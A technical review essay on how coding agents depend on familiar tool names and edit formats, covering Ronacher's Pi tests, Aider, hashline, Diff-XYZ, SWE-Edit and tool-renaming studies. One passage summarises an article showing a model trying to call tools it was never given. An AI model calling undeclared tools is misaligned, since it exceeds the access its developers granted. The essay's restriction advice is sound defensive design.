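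Choosing a tool by its familiar name and ignoring its description is a case of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that works in training but fails when conditions change. This shortcut can't be detected from the training score. Suppose an agent has one tool for forecasts and another for past weather, and answers 90% of questions correctly when it picks the right tool. Its training score is 90% no matter how often it relies on the name alone, because in training the name always leads to the right tool.

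Now the developer renames both tools. When the agent reads the descriptions it still scores 90%, but when it looks for a familiar name it finds none and has to guess. With two tools, half the guesses are right, which gives a score of 45%. Overall its accuracy is

0.9 × (1 − *s*) + 0.45 × *s* = 0.9 − 0.45*s*.

An agent that always reads the descriptions still scores 90%, one that reads them half the time scores 67.5%, and one that never reads them scores 45%. The developer could not have known from the training score which of these agents the training had produced.

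Testing on new questions wouldn't reveal this problem either. Tajdini and colleagues point out that an agent that relies on a shortcut can still succeed at new tasks under the old interface. A developer who evaluates a model only in its training harness will see the score improve and have no sign that the model depends on that interface.

Some failures of this kind don't produce an error message, so they are harder to notice than Pi's rejected edits. If a developer adds a cheaper forecast tool that does the same job, an agent that chooses tools by name will keep calling the expensive one, and every call will be valid.

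A model won't necessarily learn the shortcut of recognising tool names when reading schemas earns the same reward. If it already reads schemas well when reinforcement learning begins, training doesn't reward it for switching. Which policy it learns depends on what it could do beforehand and which policy is easier to learn, and the argument doesn't establish either. Researchers can rename a trained agent's tools to measure how often models learn the shortcut. Tajdini and colleagues also propose training the model to make matching choices under two versions of an interface as a remedy.

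Ronacher's case is at most a mild version of this shortcut. A model that ignored Pi's schema and wrote an edit from memory would have used `old_string` and `new_string`. Opus 4.8 used Pi's list and field names, and it reproduced the quoted code byte for byte. It evidently used most of the schema and made a mistake only in where to end an entry.

### How a better model could be narrower

More training in one harness can improve a model's coding while strengthening its tendency to use that harness's call format. Ronacher writes that a better-trained model "might actually fight you harder because its prior is stronger". The prior is the call format the model would be likely to produce without the current schema.

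A model can become more dependent on its interface without becoming worse in other harnesses. Suppose an older model solves 60% of tasks in any harness, while its successor solves 75% in the harness it was trained in and 70% elsewhere. The successor loses 5 points when it moves to another harness, but it is still the better choice everywhere. If it solved only 55% of tasks elsewhere, users of other harnesses would do better to keep the older model.

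Ronacher's figures don't show which of these situations Pi's users are in. He measured invalid calls, and Claude can usually try again after one, so Opus 4.8 may well solve more problems in Pi than Opus 4.5 did, even with a higher rate of rejected edits. He also chose not to test Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's newer models, because he suspected that Anthropic's safety classifiers might silently switch him to Opus. The idea that better models are worse at unfamiliar schemas therefore rests on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

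### Other explanations for the stray fields

Difficulty alone doesn't explain why newer Claude models have trouble with Pi's schema, because older ones didn't. The schema may still be harder to write than Claude Code's. It puts the code inside a JSON list, so the model has to escape the code and then close several layers of brackets in the right order. Claude Code's flat arguments avoid most of this. The added difficulty could contribute if newer models tend to write longer edits, or several at once, which would give them more chances to make a mistake.

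Pi's history shows that a confusing schema can cause invalid calls. According to Pi's *Changelog* (2026), on 27 March 2026 the edit tool became able to make several replacements in one call. For two days the tool mixed a single-edit form, with `oldText` and `newText` at the top level, and a multi-edit form. This caused repeated invalid calls and retries, so on 29 March Pi made the `edits` list the only permitted form. The nested schema that Ronacher tested was therefore introduced to fix invalid calls, and was about three months old at the time.

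The old single-edit form would make a useful test because it is flat like Claude Code's tool but has different argument names. If Opus 4.8 added stray fields there too, nesting couldn't be their main cause. If the stray fields disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the flat form is both easier to write and closer to Claude Code's.

The evidence also comes from very few conversations. Ronacher looked for transcripts that triggered the fault, and the 20% figure comes from a session that did, so the rate for the average Pi user could be far lower. He doesn't say how often he ran older Claude models on those transcripts, so they may also add stray fields at a low rate that he didn't happen to see.

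The link to training is an inference as well. Anthropic's customers use a version of Claude Code that repairs calls, but Anthropic could train its models in a stricter version. A repair also doesn't always mean that the current model makes the mistake. Ronacher presumes that Claude Code accepts `old_str` because earlier models trained on Anthropic's documented editor tool, which uses that name. Claude Code might instead accept it to support old conversations. Pi has a silent repair for that purpose. Since version 0.64.0, it has moved a top-level `oldText` and `newText` into the `edits` list when a user resumes a session from before the change.

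### Why Codex models might be different

Ronacher tested every Codex model except GPT-5.6, which wasn't available to him, and none showed the same decline. OpenAI also trains its Codex models in the presence of one harness, according to Chua, so training in a single harness can't be enough to produce stray fields.

The result is easier to reconcile with Ronacher's own account, which depends on a harness that tolerates errors and a competing schema for the same kind of edit. OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches, so they may have no strong tendency to end a JSON string replacement in a particular way. OpenAI's patch program also tolerates errors, but only in the spaces at the ends of lines, which would encourage different mistakes.

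OpenAI's servers may also hide the problem. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) describes how a model can try to call a tool that the developer hasn't given it. In the demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 has one declared tool, `read_url`, and a system prompt stating that tools imported by the user become available. The article recommends that companies restrict models to their declared tools, and gives OpenAI's API as an example of an API that does this.

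That restriction applies to tool names, while Claude's stray fields were inside a call to a tool that Pi did offer. But if OpenAI's servers also constrained the arguments in Ronacher's tests, the tests would not have revealed a Codex model's tendency to add such fields. A fair comparison would turn off enforcement for both companies' models and run them on the same transcripts with the same schema.

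### Enforcing the schema in Pi

Willison, commenting on Ronacher's report, asked whether harnesses such as Pi should include several edit tools and give each model the one it handles best. Cursor already does this. Doing it for Claude would mean imitating Claude Code's edit tool, which Anthropic doesn't document. Anthropic's published text editor uses a different format, so a developer who follows the documentation won't match the format Ronacher believes Claude was trained on. OpenAI's Codex harness is open, so developers can copy it.

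Pi has kept its own schema and started enforcing it. Version 0.84.2 added strict schema enforcement as an experimental option for Pi's read, bash, edit and write tools. According to Pi's *Changelog*, version 0.86.0 turned on a setting called "strict-prefer" by default for those tools and for PowerShell. The name suggests that Pi enforces the schema only where a model's provider supports it. A later release extended strict tools to more ways of serving Gemini models.

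Enforcing schemas also has drawbacks. Ronacher notes that Anthropic limits how complex a tool's definition can be in strict mode and refuses requests that exceed the limit, which he presumes is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode. He had also been wary of constrained decoding because it can lower the quality of a model's output. The stray fields made him more inclined to use it anyway, because he thinks a harness needs firmer guarantees if new models are better at solving tasks but worse at following unfamiliar schemas.

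Pi uses better error messages for mistakes that a schema can't block. One of its newer features lets a model write a short JavaScript program that calls Pi's tools. Since version 1.0.0, if the program refers to `tools.Bash`, the error message suggests `tools.bash`. The capital letter matches the style of Claude Code's `Edit` tool, though Pi's developers don't say which models make this mistake.

Neither Ronacher's post nor Pi's release notes include an explanation from Anthropic. Later Claude models are also harder to check through ordinary use of Pi. Pi added Claude Opus 5.5 in version 0.87.1, after enforcement had become the default for the edit tool. If Opus 5.5 has the same tendency to add a field, the server blocks the field before Pi's users can see it. Testing whether the tendency has grown or faded would require turning enforcement off and replaying long sessions like the one in which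 Ronacher found the 20% rate.

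## The case that format design matters more than familiarity

A model may write bad patches because it has had too little practice with them or because patches are hard to write, and only the lack of practice would be lock-in. Training on an unfamiliar format should end the trouble it causes, but a hard format should still cause more errors than an easy one after equal training on both. Developers who build harnesses for many models tend to blame hard formats, and their evidence is better than OpenAI's or Cursor's in that they publish numbers.

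### Aider's switch to unified diffs

Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, often left out code when it edited a long file and wrote a comment such as "...add logic here..." in its place. Aider's developer built a benchmark of 89 Python refactoring tasks that provoke this behavior. He tested the model with Aider's usual search-and-replace blocks and then with unified diffs, the format that `git diff` prints, but without the line numbers.

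GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with the blocks and 61% with the diffs. An older GPT-4 from June 2023 went from 26% to 59%, although 28% of the files were too long for it to read. With 89 tasks, the standard error of each difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain either result.

Search/replace blocks and unified diffs specify the same operation. Aider takes the unchanged and removed lines of a diff as the old text and the unchanged and added lines as the new text, then replaces the old with the new. GPT-4 Turbo passed about 36 more tasks with the diffs than with the blocks. Reduced laziness doesn't fully explain this gain, because the number of tasks with lazy comments fell only from 12 to 4.

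Aider's developer attributes this result partly to familiarity, though it looks like evidence for design. His first rule is to choose a format the model already knows. Unified diffs are common in public code, so a model can learn them in general training, before any company trains it to use an edit tool.

His other experiments are better evidence for design because they keep the diffs and change something else. Aider's prompt tells the model to rewrite whole functions or blocks instead of single lines. Without that instruction, editing errors rose by 30–50%. `git diff` normally shows single-line changes, so the less familiar style of diff worked better. When he turned off Aider's tolerance for imperfect diffs, errors rose ninefold. He also found that GPT models edit code worse when they have to put it inside JSON, despite OpenAI's extensive support for JSON and function calls.

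### Hashline on a short file

A sharper test of familiarity is a format that no model has trained on. Can Bölük, who posts as _can1357, in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026), describes one called hashline. Bölük is a security researcher who maintains oh-my-pi, a fork of the coding agent Pi. In his harness, every line that the model reads comes with a tag made of the line number and a short hash, a code computed from the line's content. Part of `primes.py` might look like this, with made-up hashes:

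```
18:c4|    primes = []
19:7b|    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
20:e1|        if is_prime(num):
```

The model adds the missing colon by sending the harness a command to replace line `19:7b` with a corrected line. It copies a five-character tag, whereas a string replacement would have to quote some or all of the old line's 34 characters. It can also replace a range of lines or insert text after one. Repeated lines are not ambiguous, because their numbers differ.

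The hash protects against stale edits. If someone changes line 19 after the model has read it, the new content almost always has a different hash, and the harness rejects the model's edit. With two hexadecimal digits, as in Bölük's example, a changed line has a 1 in 256 chance of keeping its old hash.

Hashline's tags add tokens to everything the model reads, and inserting a line renumbers all the lines below it, so the model needs new tags before it can edit those lines. Plain line numbers would use fewer tokens, but Bölük's comparison doesn't include them, so it doesn't show how much the hashes contribute.

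### Sixteen models and three edit tools

Bölük compared hashline with string replacement and a patch format across 16 models. For each task, a program took a file from React, a JavaScript library, and introduced a small bug, such as a swapped operator, a flipped true/false value or a deleted guard clause. The model received a plain-English description of the bug and tools to read, edit and write files. It passed if its final file matched the original after automatic formatting. Each model attempted the 180 tasks three times with each format, for 540 attempts per format.

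Patches were the worst-performing edit format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline, so it could fix most of the bugs but usually failed to write the fixes as working patches. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens once it no longer had to retry failed edits.

These large gains are all relative to patches. Bölük writes that hashline matched or beat string replacement for most models. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, 5 points above its score with string replacement. That difference is about twice the standard error for two sets of 540 independent attempts, so it is probably real but not certain.

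The post has no table of results for each model and doesn't mention how OpenAI's models scored. Two readers filled in some of this in the Hacker News thread *Improving 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon. Only the Harness Changed*. The user matheist wrote that the two Codex models in the benchmark did better with string replacement than with patches, and that they were the only models to do worse with hashline. Bolwin wrote that hashline did worse than string replacement for 8 of the 16 models.

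Both readers can be right if matheist was comparing hashline with patches. The Codex models would then have done best with string replacement, second best with patches and worst with hashline. This would also explain why Bölük writes that patches were worst for "nearly" every model. On that reading, training did help, since only the models that OpenAI trains to write patches did better with patches than with hashline. But it didn't help those models enough to make patches better than string replacement.

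matheist objects that this was an unfair test of the Codex models. Codex constrains a patch to a grammar as the model writes it, and Bölük's benchmark apparently didn't. A grammar would have prevented malformed patches, so the Codex models may do better with patches in Codex than they did here.

### What a new format can rule out

No model could have trained on hashline before Bölük invented it, whereas string replacement is common, and Bolwin thinks most models are now tuned for it. Hashline still beat string replacement for several models, so its design must have made up for their unfamiliarity with it.

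Familiarity could still matter. Suppose hashline scores *e* points higher because it is easier to use, and practice with string replacement adds *f* points to that format's score. The benchmark measures only the difference, *e* − *f*, so a tie could mean that both effects are near zero or that both are large and cancel out. Hashline also isn't completely unfamiliar, since compilers and search tools print a line number and a colon before each line of code too.

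The patch failures are even harder to interpret. Grok and GLM may have failed because patches require copying several lines and marking each one correctly, or because their developers never trained them on OpenAI's notation. Bölük himself blames unfamiliarity, writing that these models "just don't speak the language".

### Undoing small bugs is a narrow test

Another Hacker News commenter, woah, called the benchmark a "narrow find and replace metric" and estimated how many tokens a 5-point gain would save in practice. If a failed edit doubles the tokens needed for that edit, fixing 5% of edits saves about 5% of the tokens spent on editing. If editing uses a third of all tokens, the total saving is 1.7%. The commenter thinks editing uses a much smaller share and puts the saving below 1%.

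A model can also fix a bug in a valid way and still fail the benchmark because its file differs from the original. Most of the bugs affect only a line or two, which favours a format that edits by line. Renaming a variable throughout a file may be easier with search and replace.

Simple bugs are useful for comparing formats, though. When the task description nearly states the fix, most of the difference in results between two edit tools should come from how well the model writes the edit. But the benchmark can't measure how much that difference matters in a long job.

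A small retest found no clear winner between hashline and string replacement. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin tested three models on 20 tasks in each of Python, TypeScript and Rust. Averaged over the models, hashline scored 68% on Python against 83% for string replacement. The two tied at 80% on TypeScript, and hashline was slightly ahead on Rust, at 78% against 75%. Each figure is based on 60 attempts, so even the gap on Python is only about two standard errors. nwyin also notes that Bölük's harness checks code with a language server and passes errors back to the model, so the model can try to repair a bad edit.

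Of 20 failed string replacements, about 8 included line numbers in the old text, like quoting a line from `primes.py` with "19:" at the start. About 11 quoted code that wasn't in the file, and only one had a spacing mistake. nwyin's harness can accept text with the wrong spacing, but this feature was never triggered. Aider's GPT-4 models had needed a lot of this kind of leniency. The need to copy text exactly, which is the main complaint against string replacement, may have become much less of a problem since then.

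### Writing an edit when the answer is known

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), a study from the programming software company JetBrains, tests how models handle edit formats without asking them to solve a coding problem. It uses 1,000 real edits in five programming languages. In one of its three tasks, the model receives the old code and the new code and only has to write the edit that turns the old code into the new. The prompt describes the edit format and includes an example.

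They tested four formats: a standard unified diff, a unified diff without line numbers, a version that replaces the plus sign, minus sign and space with the words ADD, DEL and CON, and search-and-replace blocks. The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the right file for six of the models:

| Model | Unified diff | No line numbers | Word markers | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
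| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 1% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 8% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 44% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 83% | 66% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 76% | 36% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 17% | 1% | 68% |

Five of the six models did best with search and replace, including GPT-4.1, even though it was trained on V4A patches. The comparison didn't include V4A. GPT-4.1 scored 26 points lower with the most similar format tested, the unified diff without line numbers, than with search and replace. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search and replace is easier because each replacement is independent, whereas the parts of a diff have to agree with each other.

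The column for word markers is evidence for familiarity. ADD, DEL and CON carry the same information as the usual symbols and are harder to confuse with code, so they should have been at least as easy to use. Instead, GPT-4.1's score fell from 81% to 8%. Glukhov and colleagues think the longer markers made the format more complex. But a model that slipped back into ordinary plus and minus signs would get a similar score, and it would have learned that habit from millions of public diffs.

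Removing the line numbers also hurt the OpenAI models, even though the software that applied the diffs almost always ignored them. Perhaps the numbers help a model keep its edits in order, or perhaps a diff without them looks less like the ones in its training data.

Training gave GPT-4.1 a default edit format, V4A, but a few lines of instructions were enough to override it. When the prompt asked for a unified diff without describing the format, more than half of the model's answers were in V4A, and only 34% of its edits were exactly right. When the prompt included a short description of the unified diff, 99% of the answers were readable as diffs and 76% of the edits were exactly right.

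The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 50% with unified diffs and only 7% with search and replace, while the larger models did better with search and replace. So how hard a format is depends on the model. This is a problem for any calculation that compares two companies' models and assumes that patches are equally hard for both. GPT-4 models in Aider had also done better with unified diffs, although on long refactoring tasks and with software that was very tolerant of errors.

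The benchmark is limited because all its models date from 2025 or earlier and none of them reasoned before answering. It also gave them the finished code at the start, which real agents don't have.

### Handing the edit to a second model

Some developers let the main model avoid edit formats. According to Bölük, Cursor trained a 70-billion-parameter model whose only job is to merge a draft edit into a file. Microsoft tested a similar arrangement on full repair tasks. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the main agent explains a change in plain language and a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, writes the edit. A separate instance of GPT-5 mini reads files and returns only the relevant parts.

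With GPT-5 as the main agent, this system solved 72.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.9% for a standard agent, and cost 17.9% less. The standard agent used Anthropic's string-replacement editor, and 93.4% of GPT-5's edits with it had no formatting error. GPT-5 therefore worked well with a rival's format, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with OpenAI's patch tool.

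Three other models had more trouble with the same editor:

| Main agent | Edits without errors, alone | With SWE-Edit | Problems solved, alone | With SWE-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% | 93.9% | 56.7% | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% | 94.8% | 58.8% | 62.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.6% | 95.9% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

GPT-5 mini also writes its edits as search-and-replace blocks, or rewrites the file if that suits the change better, so the improvement doesn't show that string replacement is too hard for these models. Much of the improvement must have come from giving the job to a different model, which starts with only the file and an instruction. A long history of files and failed attempts may cause more errors than the format does. Ronacher's stray fields also appeared only after a long conversation.

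The table also shows that failed edits can have little effect on whether a problem gets solved. The share of clean edits rose by 13 to 18 points, while the share of solved problems rose by only 2 to 4. With two runs on 100 problems, gains that small could be due to chance for any one model. Agents can usually retry, so most bad edits add time and expense but don't prevent a solution.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write the edits. They used reinforcement learning on 2,800 examples from public code, with eight attempts at each and a reward for matching the real change. The model could choose between string replacement and rewriting the whole file. In the full agent, its share of clean edits rose from 68.6% to 81.1%.

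The paper presents this as evidence for choosing the format to suit the task, but its control experiment favours practice. A copy of the model trained only on string replacement reached 80.2%. Training in one fixed format therefore brought 11.6 of the 12.5 points, and the freedom to choose added 0.9. That freedom also made the agent about 12% cheaper to run.

### One base model, two formats

An experiment could separate difficulty from familiarity by training two copies of one base model on the same edits, one copy on string replacement and the other on patches, and then testing both copies on both formats. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

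| | Tested on string replacement | Tested on patches |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on string replacement | 90% | 60% |
| Trained on patches | 80% | 80% |

The copy trained on string replacement scores 90% in that format, and the copy trained on patches scores 80% in its own, so patches are 10 points harder after equal training. Reading down each column shows that training on the tested format adds 10 points for string replacement and 20 for patches. The two rows would be the same if training didn't tie a model to its format.

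The nearest published experiment provides half of such a table. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the same edits in different formats and tested each copy in its own format. These are the average shares of tasks solved at the first attempt on five sets of problems:

| Edit format | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole function | 57.3% |
| Whole program | 57.1% |
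| Quoted lines, at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Quoted lines, as little context as possible | 45.7% |
| Unified diff, three lines of context | 33.2% |
| Unified diff, no context | 14.1% |

Some formats clearly remain harder after equal training. The two lowest-scoring unified diffs depend on line numbers because the software that applied them used only those numbers to place each edit. If the model wrote 18 for line 19 of `primes.py`, the software would replace the wrong line without reporting an error. Nearly all of these diffs applied, but many broke the code. Numbering the lines in the prompt raised the lowest score from 14.1% to 31.1%, still far below every format that doesn't use line numbers.

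Among the formats that don't need line numbers, well-designed ones work nearly as well as rewriting the whole program. In the whole-function format, the model would fix line 19 by quoting and rewriting all of `get_primes`, and this worked just as well as rewriting the program. With a larger model of 14 billion parameters, quoting lines with context scored less than 2 points below rewriting the program.

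But equal fine-tuning doesn't make the formats equally familiar. The base model had already been trained on vast amounts of ordinary code, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that whole functions work well because, unlike loose fragments, they look like that code. So a format can be hard partly because general training included little like it. This can't explain the low scores of unified diffs, though, since they are common in public code.

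The missing half of the table would show what happens when a copy has to use another copy's format. The extra tests would take little work, since Cheng and colleagues have released their code and their prompts differ only in a short prefix that names the format. The results might exaggerate the problem, because a small model fine-tuned on only one format may keep using that format when asked for another. GPT-4.1 could follow such a request, at least when the prompt described the format.

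## Does training cause the dependence? Tests with renamed tools

Renaming a tool separates familiarity from difficulty better than swapping edit formats does. If a shopping agent's `search` tool is renamed `find`, the new name is just as short and clear, and the tool does the same thing. If the agent then performs much worse, it probably depended on the old name. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used renaming to test whether supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs creates this dependence.

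### How the renaming works

Their protocol, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), covers 16 simulated environments in which an agent carries out tasks by writing actions as text. Six come from the AgentBench benchmark and ten from another, AgentGym. The environments include a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld), databases, word games and an online shop (WebShop). ALFWorld and WebShop are in both benchmarks.

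A program between the agent and the environment replaces the action names in everything the agent reads. When the agent writes a new name, the program translates it back, so the tasks and the effects of the actions stay the same. Gu and colleagues tried two sets of new names. The first uses synonyms, so in AgentGym's ALFWorld `go to` becomes `navigate to` and `take` becomes `grab`. The second replaces the same two actions with the meaningless symbols `z1` and `z2`, and the agent has to work out from the prompt what they do. The old names no longer work and return an error message.

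The effect of renaming is the average of the two renamed scores minus the original score:

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀,

where s₀ is the score with the old names, s₁ with synonyms and s₂ with symbols. A negative Δ means that renaming hurt.

Gu and colleagues intended the renamed tasks to be no harder than the originals, but some were. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the renaming program also replaced action names where the prompt used them as ordinary words. In the version that replaces names with symbols, the prompt says that the agent can "look-up the game z2 by z2", where z2 stands for "inventory". Before any training on these tasks, Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, scored 42% with the original prompt and 24% with this one.

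Renaming can lower performance without memorisation in other kinds of work too. *ALIAS* (2026) tested models on specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how software should behave. Renaming lowered a Qwen model's correctness by 4.9 points on tasks it hadn't seen in training. A trained agent's drop in performance after renaming is therefore informative only when compared with the same model's drop before training.

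### The same models before and after training

The AgentGym half of the study makes this comparison. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-12B, on AgentGym's recorded runs, and tested each one before and after. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B, out of 100, in four of the ten environments:

| Environment | Training | Old names | Synonyms | Symbols |
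|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Before | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| ALFWorld | After | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| SciWorld | Before | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| SciWorld | After | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| WebShop | Before | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| WebShop | After | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| SQLGym | Before | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| SQLGym | After | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |

In ALFWorld, Δ went from −3.5 before training to (44 + 36)/2 − 55 = −15 after it, so training increased the loss from renaming by 11.5 points. Under the new names, the trained agent did worse than the untrained one. With 200 tasks, the standard error of that 11.5 is about 6 points, so this result alone would be weak evidence, but all four models show the same pattern. Renaming lowered their ALFWorld scores by at most 3.5 points before training and by 14 to 24 after. In SciWorld, it lowered their scores by 4 to 7 points before training and by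 21 to 31 after.

Renaming the tools lowered each of the four models' average score across all ten environments by 1 to 3 points before training and by 4 to 11 points after. So this kind of training creates dependence on tool names, though most of the drop comes from a few environments.

Much of what the agents learned also carried over to the renamed tools. Training raised Qwen3-14B's SciWorld score by 27 points with the old names, 14 with synonyms and 4 with symbols. In WebShop, the gain was 79 points with the old names and more than 70 with either set of new ones. Renaming caused no loss in SQLGym, where the agent writes database queries.

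Low scores before training make some of these comparisons unfair, because an agent that scores 9.6 in WebShop can lose at most 9.6 points. ALFWorld and SciWorld are better tests for the Qwen models, which scored around 50 in both before training.

The fine-tuning was also crude. With the old tool names, Qwen3-14B solved all 25 mazes in one environment before fine-tuning and only 8 after. A company would presumably notice such damage and not release the model.

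### The collapse in AgentBench's shop

The largest drops come from AgentBench. The AgentLM models are versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, fine-tuned on runs recorded in AgentBench. Renaming `search` and `click` to `query` and `select` cut AgentLM-14b's WebShop score from 61.2 to 4.4. Replacing the names with symbols lowered it to 3.1. The 7b and 70b versions did no better.

These numbers are weaker evidence about training than the ALFWorld ones, because Gu and colleagues compared AgentLM with OpenAI models and didn't test Llama 2 without the fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 scored 46.0 with the old names, 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols, so an old model could use the renamed tools. The much newer GPT-5-mini scored 36.2, 34.2 and 1.3 in the same three conditions. It wasn't fine-tuned on these runs, and Gu and colleagues don't explain why its score fell so far with symbols. Something in OpenAI's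 own training may have caused the drop, or the symbol prompt may confuse some models for reasons unrelated to the old names.

Training on the same shop didn't always have this result. In AgentGym's version, three of the four trained models scored 86 to 89 points with the original names and at least 76 with either set of new names. Their training data contained 3,930 shopping runs, while AgentLM's contained 351. But these models are also newer than AgentLM, so the comparison doesn't show that more data helps.

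The results in the database environment are just as puzzling, because AgentLM-70b's score fell from 42 to 2 when synonyms replaced the tool names, but the scores of the two smaller AgentLM models, fine-tuned on the same data, did not fall.

### Agents that prefer the old names

Some trained agents keep using the old names even after they are told not to in an error message. One agent in WebShop wrote `click[delft]`, was told to use `press`, and wrote `click[xx-large]` next. After training, Gemma3-4B made 13 or 14 such calls per SciWorld task, compared with almost none before.

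In ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B seems to have adopted the new names but chosen its actions less well with them. It used an old name only 0.3 times per task on average, which would not easily account for its loss of 11 or 19 points. If it got stuck repeating an old name, those calls would be concentrated in a few tasks, and if it corrected itself, each call would waste only one turn.

Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both work. They gave each action two names with the same effect, the old one and its synonym, and counted how often the agent used each. Interface Reliance (IR) is the typical ratio between the two counts over K tasks:

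IR = exp[(1/K) Σ log((n_old + 1)/(n_new + 1))].

The added 1 prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference, and a higher value means the agent favours the old names. Since an agent might favour whichever name it reads first, the researchers ran every test twice, reversing the order of the names the second time.

Suppose an agent does three tasks (the counts are invented):

| Task | Calls with old name | Calls with new name | Ratio after adding 1 |
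|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three ratios multiply to 8, and the cube root of 8 is 2, so IR is 2. An ordinary average would give 3.5, because the first task would dominate it.

Training raised IR in SciWorld from 0.79 to 3.94 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, IR stayed close to 1 for every model.

The highest IR in the paper, 15.5, is for AgentLM-13b (apparently the same model as AgentLM-14b) in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. In that test, the researchers renamed only the THOUGHT and ACTION labels that the agent writes before its text, not the household actions. They also calculated IR with 0.5 and 2 in place of the added 1, and all three results fit an agent that writes about 14 or 15 old labels per task and never a new one. The same habit would give a higher IR in longer tasks, so IR is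 better for detecting a preference than for measuring its strength.

In WebShop, AgentLM-13b had an IR of 1.00, even though renaming the tools had reduced its score to nearly zero. Gu and colleagues interpret values near 1 as a weak preference for the old names. If that is right, this preference can't have caused the drop. But a task in which the agent makes no valid calls has a ratio of 1/1, so an agent that hardly acted would also have an IR of 1. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

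### How the dependence changes during training

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over AgentLM's data and tested it after each pass. In the database environment, early training raised the score under the original tool names, lowered it under the new names and raised IR. With further training, the score under the new names recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker in an environment where the agent operates a Linux computer. In SciWorld, two models trained for eight passes continued to score lower under the new names than under the original ones.

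A developer who used the ordinary score to decide when to stop training might have stopped when the dependence was at its worst. The before-and-after comparison on AgentGym used a single training pass, so longer training might have reduced some of the losses, but evidently not those in SciWorld.

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have to learn many actions from limited data. SciWorld has 26 action names and ALFWorld has 13, while SQLGym has only one. Other environments don't fit this explanation. AgentBench's WebShop has two action names and the worst collapse. A weather environment has 19 tools and only 311 training runs, yet trained agents almost never used its old names.

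### A new name that resembles the old one

The effect of renaming a tool also depends on the new name. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places, distances and ticket prices, then renamed one tool at a time. The trained model answered 82.3% of questions correctly with the original names. Renaming `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` lowered accuracy to 78.5%, while renaming it to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered accuracy to 66.9%. Before training, neither change lowered the model's accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

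The name closer to the original did more harm. A likely reason is that training has made `adult` by far the most likely continuation after `get_`, where the new name requires a `1`. A name that starts with `fetch` departs from the learned sequence at the first token. Adding a version number to a tool's name might therefore cause more errors than renaming it completely.

In another test, Lv and colleagues kept the old name but changed its description to forbid the old use, and added a new tool that did the job. Partway through training, the model called the forbidden ticket-price tool about 15 times as often as it had before training. Its accuracy was 37%, compared with 81% on the ordinary test. This is the clearest case here of a learned name overriding a description, the shortcut Tajdini and colleagues warned about.

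All of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of 2026. They were trained to imitate examples with one fixed set of names, and were tested in the same environments they were trained in. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train much larger models, partly by reinforcement learning, and Lv and colleagues found that model copies trained with reinforcement learning generally worked better with changed tools. The results show that agent training can create the dependence, but not how dependent commercial coding agents are.

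### Names that models know from general training

In SQLGym, models used the old name before any training on the task. An action there is a code block labeled `sql`, which Gu and colleagues changed to `query`. Gemma3-4B used the old label about seven times per task before training and 0.4 times after. GPT-4o-mini used it about once per task. Code blocks labeled `sql` are common in public documents, so these models had probably learned the convention long before any agent training.

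Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, argue that pretraining is a common source of wrong tool names. The models they studied, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, often call a tool that sounds right but isn't in the schema. They attribute this to models falling back on naming conventions from their pretraining data when the real names are unfamiliar.

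Their remedy, PA-Tool, changes the schema to suit the model. The model reads a description of a tool and proposes 32 names for it. For each name, PA-Tool counts how many of the others are nearly the same, differing by a number of character edits no greater than 20% of the length of the longest proposal. PA-Tool picks the name with the most near-copies, on the theory that a model repeatedly proposes names it has often seen. A lookup table then maps the new names to the real tools. Generating new names for a benchmark with 199 tools took about 10 seconds.

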